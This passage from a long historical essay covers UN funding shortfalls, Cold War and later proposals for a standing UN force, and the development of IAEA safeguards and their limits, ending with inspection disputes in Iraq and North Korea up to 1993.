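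The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that "we don't have cash beyond August" (The Hitavada, *UN risks going broke by Aug end*, 2026). The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China had yet to pay some $430 million for 2026. The UN also had to credit members for unspent budget funds, even when the funds were unspent because members had never paid them. The Assembly suspended that rule at the end of June.

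The UN was still operating in October, when India complained of $1.46 billion owed to the regular budget and $4.1 billion owed for peacekeeping (Rao, 2026, *India concerned over UN liquidity, high arrears*). The United States planned to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*.

In 1965 Goldberg claimed that the United States had a right not to pay for particular operations it opposed. By 2026 the United States was also withholding regular dues, which pay for the staff and meetings that every other UN activity depends on. In November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, complained in Sputnik's *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026) that the American debt was affecting the UN's work.

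## Later plans for a United Nations force, from 1961 to today

While the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over the UN force in the Congo, they agreed on paper that the UN should one day have an army able to stop any aggressor. The agreement was part of a plan for "general and complete disarmament", under which countries would keep only the forces they needed for order at home. The UN force was supposed to protect them once they had disarmed.

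### The McCloy-Zorin principles of 1961

John McCloy, President John Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, negotiated through the summer of 1961 in Washington, Moscow and New York. On 20 September, Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, sent the General Assembly the resulting *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961). Under its terms, states would disarm in stages, with deadlines, and supply "agreed manpower" for a peace force that could "effectively deter or suppress any threat or use of arms". Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization would have access "without veto" to everywhere they needed to see.

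The two governments were close to war over Berlin at the time. In the Soviet record of a meeting on 27 July, Usachev and Sukhodrev's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accuses Kennedy of issuing an ultimatum before turning to disarmament. The Americans did not expect much from the principles either. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Washington to accept them partly because they would "break Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament". They also wanted to warn the press that disarmament was not imminent.

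### Whether inspectors could check the weapons that states kept

The negotiators reached agreement by dropping one clause that would have let inspectors check that the weapons and troops a country kept did not exceed the agreed levels.

Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and promises to destroy 300. Inspectors watch the 300 being cut up and report that the country has kept its promise. If it had 1,500 missiles to begin with, it now has 1,200 instead of 700, and the inspectors cannot know this unless they can search for undeclared missiles.

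Khrushchev told McCloy that monitoring set up before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence". He worried that the Americans might see what the Soviet Union had and then decide not to disarm. He offered unlimited inspection once all weapons were gone, when there would be no secrets left to protect. His worry was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than he implied, and secrecy hid this weakness. But under his plan the Americans would have had to destroy most of their weapons before they could find out whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

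McCloy restated the American demand in a letter to Zorin, who replied that his government accepted control over disarmament but not over armaments. Zorin had already raised this objection in June, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*.

The United States tried to meet the objection in its outline treaty of April 1962, later circulated to all UN members in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (Stevenson, 1962). Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each zone held, without giving their locations. Other countries would then choose a few zones. The inspected country would have to reveal exact positions only in those zones, which inspectors would search from the air and on the ground. Inspectors would search more zones as disarmament went on, until they had covered the whole country.

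The method relies on sampling. If a country has twenty zones, hides weapons in one of them and inspectors search four at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of choosing that zone. If it hides weapons in five zones, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to about 72 per cent (1 − 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17). A large violation would therefore be hard to conceal, provided inspectors found whatever was in the zones they searched. How much an inspected country revealed depended on its geography. A country with hundreds of scattered missile sites would expose only some of them at first, while one with a few sites close together could reveal most of its secrets in a single draw.

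### Two designs for the peace force

The Soviet Union had presented its own *Draft Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament under Strict International Control* (1962) a month earlier, on 15 March. It differed from the American outline on almost every important point.

| Question | Soviet draft, March 1962 | American outline, April 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| How long does disarmament take? | Four years, later changed to five | Two stages of three years, then a third with no fixed length |
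| What goes first? | All missiles, aircraft and ships that can deliver nuclear weapons, and all foreign bases, within 15 months | 30 per cent of each major type of weapon |
| What do inspectors check on the way? | Mainly what states destroy, disband or stop making | Also what states keep, zone by zone |
| What does the UN force consist of in the end? | National police units with light firearms | A force with "agreed types" of weapons, so strong that "no state could challenge it" |
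| Who commands it? | Representatives of three groups of states, by agreement | A later treaty would settle this |

Each draft favored the country that wrote it. The first stage of the Soviet draft would have removed American bombers and bases from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union an army of 1.7 million nearby. In September 1962 the Soviet Union agreed that both powers could keep a few missiles until the end of the second stage. The American draft's equal percentage cuts would have preserved the American lead in nuclear weapons for years.

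The three groups in the Soviet draft were the Western, socialist and neutral countries. After the Congo operation convinced Khrushchev that the UN Secretary-General served the West, he had demanded that a similar *troika*, or group of three, run the UN. He asked McCloy whether the Americans would ever accept a Secretary-General from a socialist country. By July 1961 he had given up a *troika* for inspections but still wanted one to command troops. The commanders would have acted only by agreement, so any group could have halted an operation already under way. The Security Council would also have had to approve the operation first, so the Soviet Union would have had both its veto and a share in the command.

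The American outline put off deciding who would control the strongest army in the world. According to a United Nations summary record from 1962, one delegate said it would be a "great problem" if any permanent member could veto the force's use after all five had disarmed. If there was no veto, he added, governments would have to decide whether the General Assembly should give the orders, and by what majority. A permanent member that had secretly rearmed could use a veto to stop the force from protecting anyone against it. But if the veto were removed, a country that had given up its own army could face an order it had voted against and have no means to resist.

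The outline also left open whether the force would have nuclear weapons. The idea of giving such weapons to an international force is older than the bomb, and the Wilson Center has published a history of it. The idea followed from the promise that no state could challenge the force, since a government with a dozen hidden bombs could defy an army that had none.

An eighteen-nation committee discussed both drafts in Geneva but reached a deadlock. The Czechoslovak delegate, quoted in another United Nations record, blamed it on disagreement about "the very nature of the disarmament process". In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They could largely monitor compliance from outside one another's territory, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor a UN army.

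### Article 43 after the Cold War

If the Cold War had been the only obstacle to giving the Council its own troops, governments should have supplied them in the 1990s. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia at first worked closely with the West. In January 1992 the Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government, and asked the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, how to strengthen the UN.

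In June 1992, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali published *An Agenda for Peace*, which proposed two kinds of armed force. The first would come from agreements under Article 43 of the UN Charter, in which member states commit troops to the Security Council. He thought the old obstacles to these agreements should no longer stand in the way, and asked the Council to open negotiations. He conceded that the forces might never be able to face a major modern army, but said they could deter a smaller one. Because the agreements would take time, he also proposed "peace enforcement units" for when the parties to a ceasefire broke it. Governments would volunteer these troops, train them at home and keep them on call. The units would carry heavier weapons than peacekeepers and serve under the Secretary-General.

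A General Assembly committee endorsed the request for Article 43 negotiations. Some delegations worried that the enforcement units would have to take sides, that governments might not want to keep troops on standby, and that the Secretary-General's staff might be unable to command the units in battle. The United Nations study of how its bodies have applied these articles covers the years to 1999 and records no formal Council meeting on Article 43 agreements in that period and no agreement with any state. In 1997 the Council dropped the subject from its list of pending business.

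The claim about the Cold War is therefore too simple. Better relations did make governments more willing to lend soldiers, and the number serving under the UN rose from about 11,500 in January 1992 to more than 70,000 at the end of 1994. But each government still decided which operations to join. The permanent members could also use force without Article 43. In November 1990 the Council had authorised a coalition led by the United States to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the coalition fought under its own generals. This gave the United States the legal advantages of a UN operation without the obligations of a standing agreement.

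### Somalia, Rwanda and the American directive

In 1993 the Council sent a UN force to Somalia with powers close to those Boutros-Ghali had in mind for his enforcement units. It was to disarm the country's militias, by force if necessary. In June Somali fighters killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. On 3 October American special forces raided a meeting of militia leaders in Mogadishu, and 18 American soldiers died in the battle that followed. The soldiers had been under American command, but many in Congress blamed the UN. Clinton announced that American troops would leave within six months.

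As a candidate in 1992, Bill Clinton wanted to explore a voluntary UN rapid deployment force. As president, he signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 in May 1994, which ruled out supporting a standing UN army or earmarking American units for UN operations. Under the directive, officials had to weigh American interests, the risks, the cost and the exit plan before voting for a new operation, and apply stricter tests before sending Americans. The president could place troops under a foreign commander for a particular operation but would never give up ultimate command.

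Rwanda was an early test of the new policy. In April 1994 soldiers and militias of the Hutu majority began murdering the Tutsi minority and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270. On 17 May the Council reversed itself and approved 5,500 troops, though American officials insisted on sending them in phases. Nineteen governments had by then promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, but Boutros-Ghali reported the following January that none had agreed to contribute. The genocide had killed at least half a million people by the time it ended in July, and most of the reinforcements arrived after that.

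Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, argued that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have prevented much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman later estimated that even a large American airlift, begun once outsiders could recognise the genocide, would have saved at most about a quarter of the victims. With a standing force, the UN would not have had to spend weeks asking governments for soldiers. But the force would still have needed aircraft to reach the landlocked country and an order from the Security Council, which voted in April 1994 to reduce the number of UN troops there.

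### Standby arrangements and SHIRBRIG

Canada and the Netherlands responded with proposals for a rapid reaction force, which in the Dutch version would have been a permanent brigade. By the end of 1996 the idea had little chance. *U.N. Rules Out Creation of a Standing Army* (Deen, 1996) quotes Kofi Annan, the incoming Secretary-General, as saying, "The membership is not ready for it." Jesse Helms, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, had accused the UN of trying to set up an army under Boutros-Ghali.

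The UN relied instead on standby arrangements, under which governments listed the units they might lend and how fast those units could move. The arrangements were meant to close the gap of three to six months between a Council vote and the full deployment of peacekeepers. Deen reports that 62 countries had said they were willing to take part, but only Jordan, Denmark, Ghana, Malaysia and Austria had signed formal agreements. The UN's military adviser thought the system might eventually supply 70,000 troops.

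Denmark also led a group of countries that founded the Standby High Readiness Brigade, known as SHIRBRIG, in December 1996. It had a small permanent headquarters near Copenhagen, common training and a pool of national units from which to form a brigade of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers within 15 to 30 days. Its main deployment was to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, after the two countries had agreed to stop fighting. Later it mostly helped set up headquarters for UN missions in Africa. Its members closed it in 2009, after struggling to provide enough troops while committed to NATO and European Union operations.

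Both schemes saved time on planning, but every government kept the right to refuse. A UN spokeswoman, Sylvana Foa, considered this reassuring: "No country commits soldiers to a peacekeeping operation if they don't want to." For a commander, it is a serious weakness. Suppose a brigade needs infantry, engineers, a hospital, helicopters and signallers, each from a different country. If each government agrees four times out of five, independently of the others, all five units arrive only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Spare units in the pool improve the odds, but they help little if every government refuses for the same reason, as happened over Rwanda. The commander of a permanent force could give the units orders as soon as the Council had voted.

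### The case for and against a standing force

Advocates have kept proposing forces whose members would work for the UN itself, as Trygve Lie's guards would have done. Brian Urquhart, a former UN under-secretary-general, suggested a force of about 5,000 volunteers in 1993, while the American politician Harold Stassen once wanted a legion of 250,000. Herro (2018), a researcher at the University of New South Wales, examined why none of these forces was ever created. The most recent plan in her study is the UN Emergency Peace Service, with about 15,000 soldiers, police and civilians who would respond to mass atrocities and disasters.

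Great powers worry about losing control of their soldiers and about paying for a force they may not want to use. Many smaller countries worry instead that the force would be used on them. China, India, Cuba and much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that stayed outside the Cold War alliances, prefer peacekeeping with the consent of the parties. Some suspect that a permanent force would serve former colonial powers under a UN flag. They have reason to, because the Security Council would give the orders and almost none of these countries has a veto there.

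Other objections are practical. NATO needed about 50,000 troops to keep order in Kosovo, far more than most of these plans would provide. Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, pointed out that up to half of Urquhart's force would often be unavailable because soldiers have to rotate. When there was no crisis, the rest might have nothing to do. At the end of 2008, members owed the UN nearly $3 billion for peace operations, so a permanent payroll would be an added risk.

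Supporters answer that a small force need only hold an airport or protect a camp until a larger one arrives. This meets the objection about size only if governments send the larger force, and they are free not to. Herro suggests that independent funding might ease fears that powerful states would control the force, and she blames part of the failure on a poorly organised campaign that never won over influential governments. She also notes that the International Criminal Court was created after decades of failed attempts. Better campaigning might win sponsors, but it would not change who gives the orders. Dick Leurdijk, who worked on the Dutch proposal, said that the need for Council approval "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests".

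### Forces for Haiti and Gaza

In 2015 the UN replaced its standby list with a new register of national units. Governments promise to deploy some of these units within 60 days, but they may still decline. In October 2025, UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of the organization's peacekeepers because it was short of money.

The Council has continued to authorise forces it does not command. On 30 September 2025 it approved a force of about 5,500 people to fight armed gangs in Haiti, with personnel volunteered by member states and mostly voluntary funding. On 17 November it authorised an international stabilisation force for Gaza, to work with a new Board of Peace under President Donald Trump. China and Russia abstained on both resolutions, neither of which obliged any country to send troops.

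## How the IAEA's inspection powers were limited, 1953–1972

On 8 December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give some of their nuclear material to a new international agency, later the IAEA, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Unlike the authority in the Baruch Plan, the agency would leave nuclear plants in the hands of governments and companies and check them through accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards. Its founding treaty gave inspectors wide rights, but only in places where states had asked for the agency's help or invited it in. After 1970 many more states had to admit inspectors, but under narrower rules.

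### From a uranium bank to a clearing house

Eisenhower hoped that the two superpowers would shrink their bomb stockpiles by depositing nuclear material with the agency. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. In a recollection quoted in Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the American official Gerard Smith said he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found".

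The United States went ahead without Moscow. In November 1954 it suggested that the agency might act as a clearing house, matching countries that wanted nuclear material with countries that had it. In 1955 it drafted a founding treaty with seven other countries, several of them uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks that July and offered the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, and the Americans partly revived the idea of a bank.

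American officials also had doubts about promoting nuclear technology, because the more they promoted it, the harder it would be to control. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued for continuing anyway, because other suppliers would sell reactors with fewer conditions. The Soviet Union, for example, asked its customers only to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel.

The IAEA's bank of nuclear material was little used. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and apply its own safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries. Direct supply also left the IAEA with little to inspect, since its inspection rights depended largely on the help it gave. It concluded its first safeguards agreement, with Japan, in 1959.

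### The rights in Article XII

Twelve governments completed the main draft of the IAEA's Statute in April 1956, and a conference of 82 states approved the final text that October. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" who deals with safeguarded material, as far as needed to account for the material and check that its use is peaceful. Officials of the host state may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. The agency can examine a reactor's design, demand operating records and approve the method for reprocessing used fuel, which separates out the plutonium.

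All these rights apply only to projects that the agency assists and to other activities that states ask it to safeguard. Joining the IAEA obliges a state to pay its dues but not to admit inspectors. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, expected in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union would probably not ask for the agency's help in the foreseeable future. These countries, which knew the most about making bombs, could therefore join without letting inspectors into any of their plants.

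Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides by simple majority, with no veto. It must call on the state to correct the breach and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear aid and ask for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference, where every member has a seat, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

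These penalties mostly take back what the agency or its members have given. They would hurt a country that depends on imported fuel, but one with its own uranium and reactors would lose much less. Harsher measures are left to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had proposed the duty to report to the Council, where, as Fischer points out, it had a veto. The arrangement resembles the compromise that Baruch did not explore in 1946.

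### India's objections

India led the opposition to stronger safeguards, with some Soviet support. India's chief spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic energy programme.

- Safeguards would divide the world in two. Countries that needed help would live under inspection, while those that did not, including the ones with bombs, would remain free of it.
- Control over plutonium would give the agency a hold on poor countries' economies. India planned to use plutonium from its first reactors as fuel for later ones, and an early draft would have let the agency decide what happened to it.
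- Safeguards on aided projects would not stop a determined government. An advanced country could accept inspection of one reactor, learn from it and build another on its own that no inspector could enter.

Other developing countries also resented the division. In 1955 an Indonesian delegate, quoted by Bechhoefer and Stein, warned against repeating the split between "haves" and "have-nots" that followed the industrial revolution.

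Bhabha's third argument was correct, but it could equally justify inspecting everything in every country, which India did not want. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that was not under IAEA inspection. Canada had supplied the reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use.

The Soviet Union stressed sovereignty. In 1955 it had committed itself in principle to a strong system of safeguards, but Fischer finds its support for one much less evident at the 1956 conference. It did not expect to receive inspectors itself, and backing India helped it win friends among the new states of Asia.

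The conference settled the plutonium dispute with a compromise. A country can keep the plutonium it needs for peaceful research and reactors, under safeguards, and the IAEA can require it to deposit only the surplus. The country can get the surplus back on request for the same purposes. The agency has never operated a store for these deposits. The Statute also requires the agency to observe "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute's other provisions and the agency's agreements with states.

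### The treaty that exempted five states

France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from developing them, and they wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Inspections no longer depended on whether a country had received aid. But the requirement does not apply to the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

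In exchange, the other members gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The promise had no deadline, and the treaty did not provide for inspection of the five arsenals. Non-nuclear states had security reasons to accept these terms, since the treaty also bound their neighbours. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that many states would probably have refused inspection without the promise of access to technology.

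All five nuclear-weapon states later volunteered to open some civilian plants to inspection, but their military plants stay closed. According to OTA, the agency picks from the lists these states provide and inspects only a few of the plants because it is short of money. As with the veto in the Security Council, the states best able to do harm had exempted themselves from the rule, and India refused to join the treaty for this reason. Any member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

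### West German and Japanese worries about secrets

West Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons but were building large nuclear industries. Their companies hoped to compete with American and British firms, whose plants the treaty exempted from inspection, in selling reactors and fuel. They feared that inspectors would interrupt production and learn how their processes worked. An inspector might come from a competitor's country or, in the German case, from the Soviet bloc.

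Companies had good reason to worry that inspections would expose their secrets. They had spent heavily on ways of making fuel and enriching uranium, and an inspector who knew enough to detect cheating might also be able to copy their methods. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants. This helped with the complaint about unequal burdens but did little to protect German and Japanese secrets.

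Scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany proposed that inspectors measure the flow of nuclear material at a few fixed points, with instruments where possible, instead of roaming through a plant. West Germany also belonged to Euratom, which had its own inspectors, and did not want a second set doing the same work. Japan demanded terms as good as Euratom's. Both countries had leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been much weaker without them. Neither ratified it until after they knew what inspection would involve, West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

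### The model agreement of 1971

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of safeguards to agreements between each country and the IAEA. A committee open to all the agency's members met in 1970 and 1971 to draft a standard text for these agreements. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, covers far more nuclear material than the Statute's safeguards did, but gives inspectors less freedom.

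| Question | Statute, Article XII | Model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Projects the IAEA assists and activities that states submit | All nuclear material in peaceful use, except in mining and ore processing |
| Where can inspectors go? | To all places with safeguarded items, at all times | On routine visits, only to agreed "strategic points" and to records |
| How much notice do they give? | None specified | A day for plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and usually a week elsewhere; some visits need none |
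| Who chooses the inspectors? | The IAEA, after consulting the state | The IAEA, but the state can reject any individual |
| What must the state reveal about a plant? | Designs, records and progress reports | The minimum necessary; sensitive designs can stay on its own premises |

Under rules from 1961, states could already reject individual inspectors and expect a week's notice. If a state's repeated rejections impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

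The model agreement also limits routine inspection time. The limit for a reactor is normally 50 person-days a year. For a plant that processes plutonium, it is 30 × √*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput in kilograms, or 450 person-days if that is higher. A plant handling 8,000 kg a year could receive up to about 2,680 person-days of inspection, equivalent to about seven inspectors every day.

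Because the formula is based on the quantity of nuclear material, the IAEA concentrates its inspections on countries with large nuclear industries, which are not necessarily the ones under suspicion. OTA found in 1995 that Germany, Japan and Canada took up 46 per cent of the safeguards budget, though few observers thought any of them likely to cheat. The IAEA could not easily shift inspections elsewhere, because its members would have objected to a political ranking of countries by trustworthiness.

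The main safeguards procedures do not cover mines, which the planners of 1946 had wanted to control first. A country may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, after making arrangements with the agency.

Suppose the IAEA suspects a state of storing plutonium in a building it never declared. Routine inspectors can enter only at strategic points, and the building contains none. The agency can request a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and to arbitration. The Board can also declare the matter "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council,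 but the inspectors cannot force their way in.

The Board also gained more discretion over reporting breaches. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains that the Statute's rule that the Board "shall" report a breach became "may" in the model agreement. The model agreement is stronger in one respect, because the Board can act without proof that a state diverted nuclear material. It can act if the agency is unable to verify that no diversion took place, once the state has had a reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

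The agreement gave the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material a government hides. In practice, inspectors compared a government's reports with what they found at the plants it had declared. OTA describes this as the job member states had implicitly given them. Governments strengthened the agency's access to undeclared sites only in the 1990s, partly through a voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol.

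### How much plutonium could go missing

Safeguards rely mainly on material accounting. Inspectors start with the amount of plutonium in a plant at the beginning of a period, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with the amount there at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero because every measurement contains some error.

A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, while the US Department of Energy has stated that 4 kg could hypothetically be enough.

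If the yearly balance has a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, its standard deviation is 80 kg, so in an honest plant the difference will fall within 80 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time. An inspector who raised the alarm whenever 8 kg seemed to be missing would accuse an honest operator almost every other year.

The IAEA accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, which sets the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg of missing material. A thief who took exactly that much would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement error could hide part of the loss. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be twice as large, 263 kg, which is enough for about 33 bombs. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been taken.

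OTA's own example gives nearly the same answer when scaled up by a quarter to 8,000 kg. It assumes a plant handling 6,400 kg of plutonium a year, for which 1 per cent is 64 kg and reliable detection begins at 211 kg, or 26 bomb quantities.

Better instruments and more frequent balances both help. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error in a monthly balance is only 6.7 kg.

| Balance | Standard deviation | Alarm level | Loss detected 95 per cent of the time | Bomb quantities |
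|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 1 per cent error | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| Yearly, 0.2 per cent error | 16 kg | 26 kg | 53 kg | 7 |
| Monthly, 1 per cent error | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 22 kg | 3 |

Monthly balances work best against a sudden theft, but twelve tests a year produce more false alarms than one. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the results are independent, a plant where nothing has been stolen has a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm a year. Keeping the yearly rate at 5 per cent would mean raising the monthly alarm threshold to about 18 kg, and only thefts of about 28 kg or more would then be detected reliably.

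A slow theft is harder to catch because a loss of 2 kg a month will not stand out in any single balance, so inspectors have to add the months together. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation for the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. Reliable detection then begins at 76 kg instead of 263 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent too high every month, the errors add up to the same 80 kg as before, and the extra balances do not help. OTA reported that errors of this kind persisted in measurements of plutonium solutions.

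Frequent balances also require inspectors to estimate how much plutonium is in tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Studies cited by OTA suggested that near-continuous accounting at large plants would still leave uncertainties or detection limits of roughly 15 to 30 kg. OTA concluded that conventional accounting could not reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a plant processing much more than 100 tonnes of used fuel annually. The plant Japan was then building at Rokkasho would process 800 tonnes a year.

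Despite these limits, a government that took 200 kg would still risk discovery. Measurement errors can go in either direction, so it could not know beforehand whether the next one would hide the theft or make it look larger. Even a moderate chance of discovery may deter a cautious government. A thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and radiation shielding. Early in the process, taking 8 kg would mean removing about 4,000 litres of highly radioactive acid.

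Accounting covers only declared plants, so even a perfect balance at one would not reveal a secret plant elsewhere. Before 1991, the IAEA never carried out a special inspection at an undeclared site.

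## What happened when nuclear inspectors were refused, 1991–2026

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later kept international inspectors out of places the inspectors had asked to see. Inspectors cannot force their way in, so each dispute went to the Security Council. The Council supported the inspectors in Iraq with sanctions, and the United States and its allies also threatened to bomb the country. The Council made a request of North Korea. It has restored sanctions on Iran, but two of its permanent members do not recognise them.

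### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and found it all present. The agency's model agreement of 1971 limited routine visits to agreed points, so the inspectors did not enter nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. Iraq was also building two large undeclared enrichment plants elsewhere.

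After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq made a second plan, which was to take the highly enriched fuel from its reactors between two inspections and use it to make a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and again found nothing missing. The bombing of Iraq in January 1991 stopped the work.

### The UN Special Commission

A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. In Resolution 687, passed on 3 April, the Security Council set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km and all material usable in nuclear weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find the banned weapons and missiles and supervise their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, with the Commission's help.

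UNSCOM had wider powers than any other international inspectorate has had. It could inspect any site in Iraq, declared or not. Under later agreements and resolutions, its staff could also arrive without notice, copy documents, question officials and fly over the whole country, using German helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq was liable for the costs, which the UN met partly from frozen Iraqi assets and later from a share of Iraq's oil sales.

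Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war, and coalition troops still held part of its south. It could not freely sell oil until the Security Council agreed that it had disarmed. American, British and French aircraft could also attack again, as they did in January 1993 after Iraq obstructed UNSCOM's flights.

The sanctions had no end date, so the United States could keep them in place by vetoing any resolution to lift them. *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Galbraith 2015) discusses this "reverse veto", which makes the Council's decisions hard to undo.

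Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. That September, Iraqi forces surrounded 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return documents about the bomb programme. In both cases the inspectors kept their evidence.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons itself in 1991, which made its later accounts hard to check. Until 1995, it denied having made biological weapons. UNSCOM demolished its main biological weapons factory the following year.

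### How UNSCOM ended

By 1997 the permanent members disagreed about how to respond to Iraqi obstruction. Russia, France and China wanted to move towards lifting the sanctions. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that year that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had given up its banned weapons. This weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate, because it now had grounds to expect sanctions whether or not it complied. In the inequality *p* × *C* > *G*, *C* should count only the harm that a government could avoid by complying.

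Iraq stopped new inspections in August 1998 and ended its remaining cooperation in October. It agreed to cooperate again in November, when American bombers were already in the air, but UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported in December that it was still obstructing his staff. After the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new Council vote, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

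Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to the Iraqi leadership's communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM. It had depended on national governments for aircraft, experts and intelligence, and those governments had their own aims.

The Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq admitted them only in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade, and they left in March 2003, just before the invasion. Inspections and sanctions had disarmed Iraq, but the United States was not convinced of this when it invaded. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

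In Iraq, enforcement first broke down at the third of its five steps, deciding on a response. The Council could no longer agree on what to do about obstruction, and after two of its members acted without its agreement, the inspectors also lost their access.

### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

North Korea allowed inspections from 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so there was probably more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like disguised waste stores. Samples of the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

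In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded access to both sites under the special inspection procedure, which covers places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused, saying that they were ordinary military sites and that the agency was acting on intelligence from an enemy. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice needed to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

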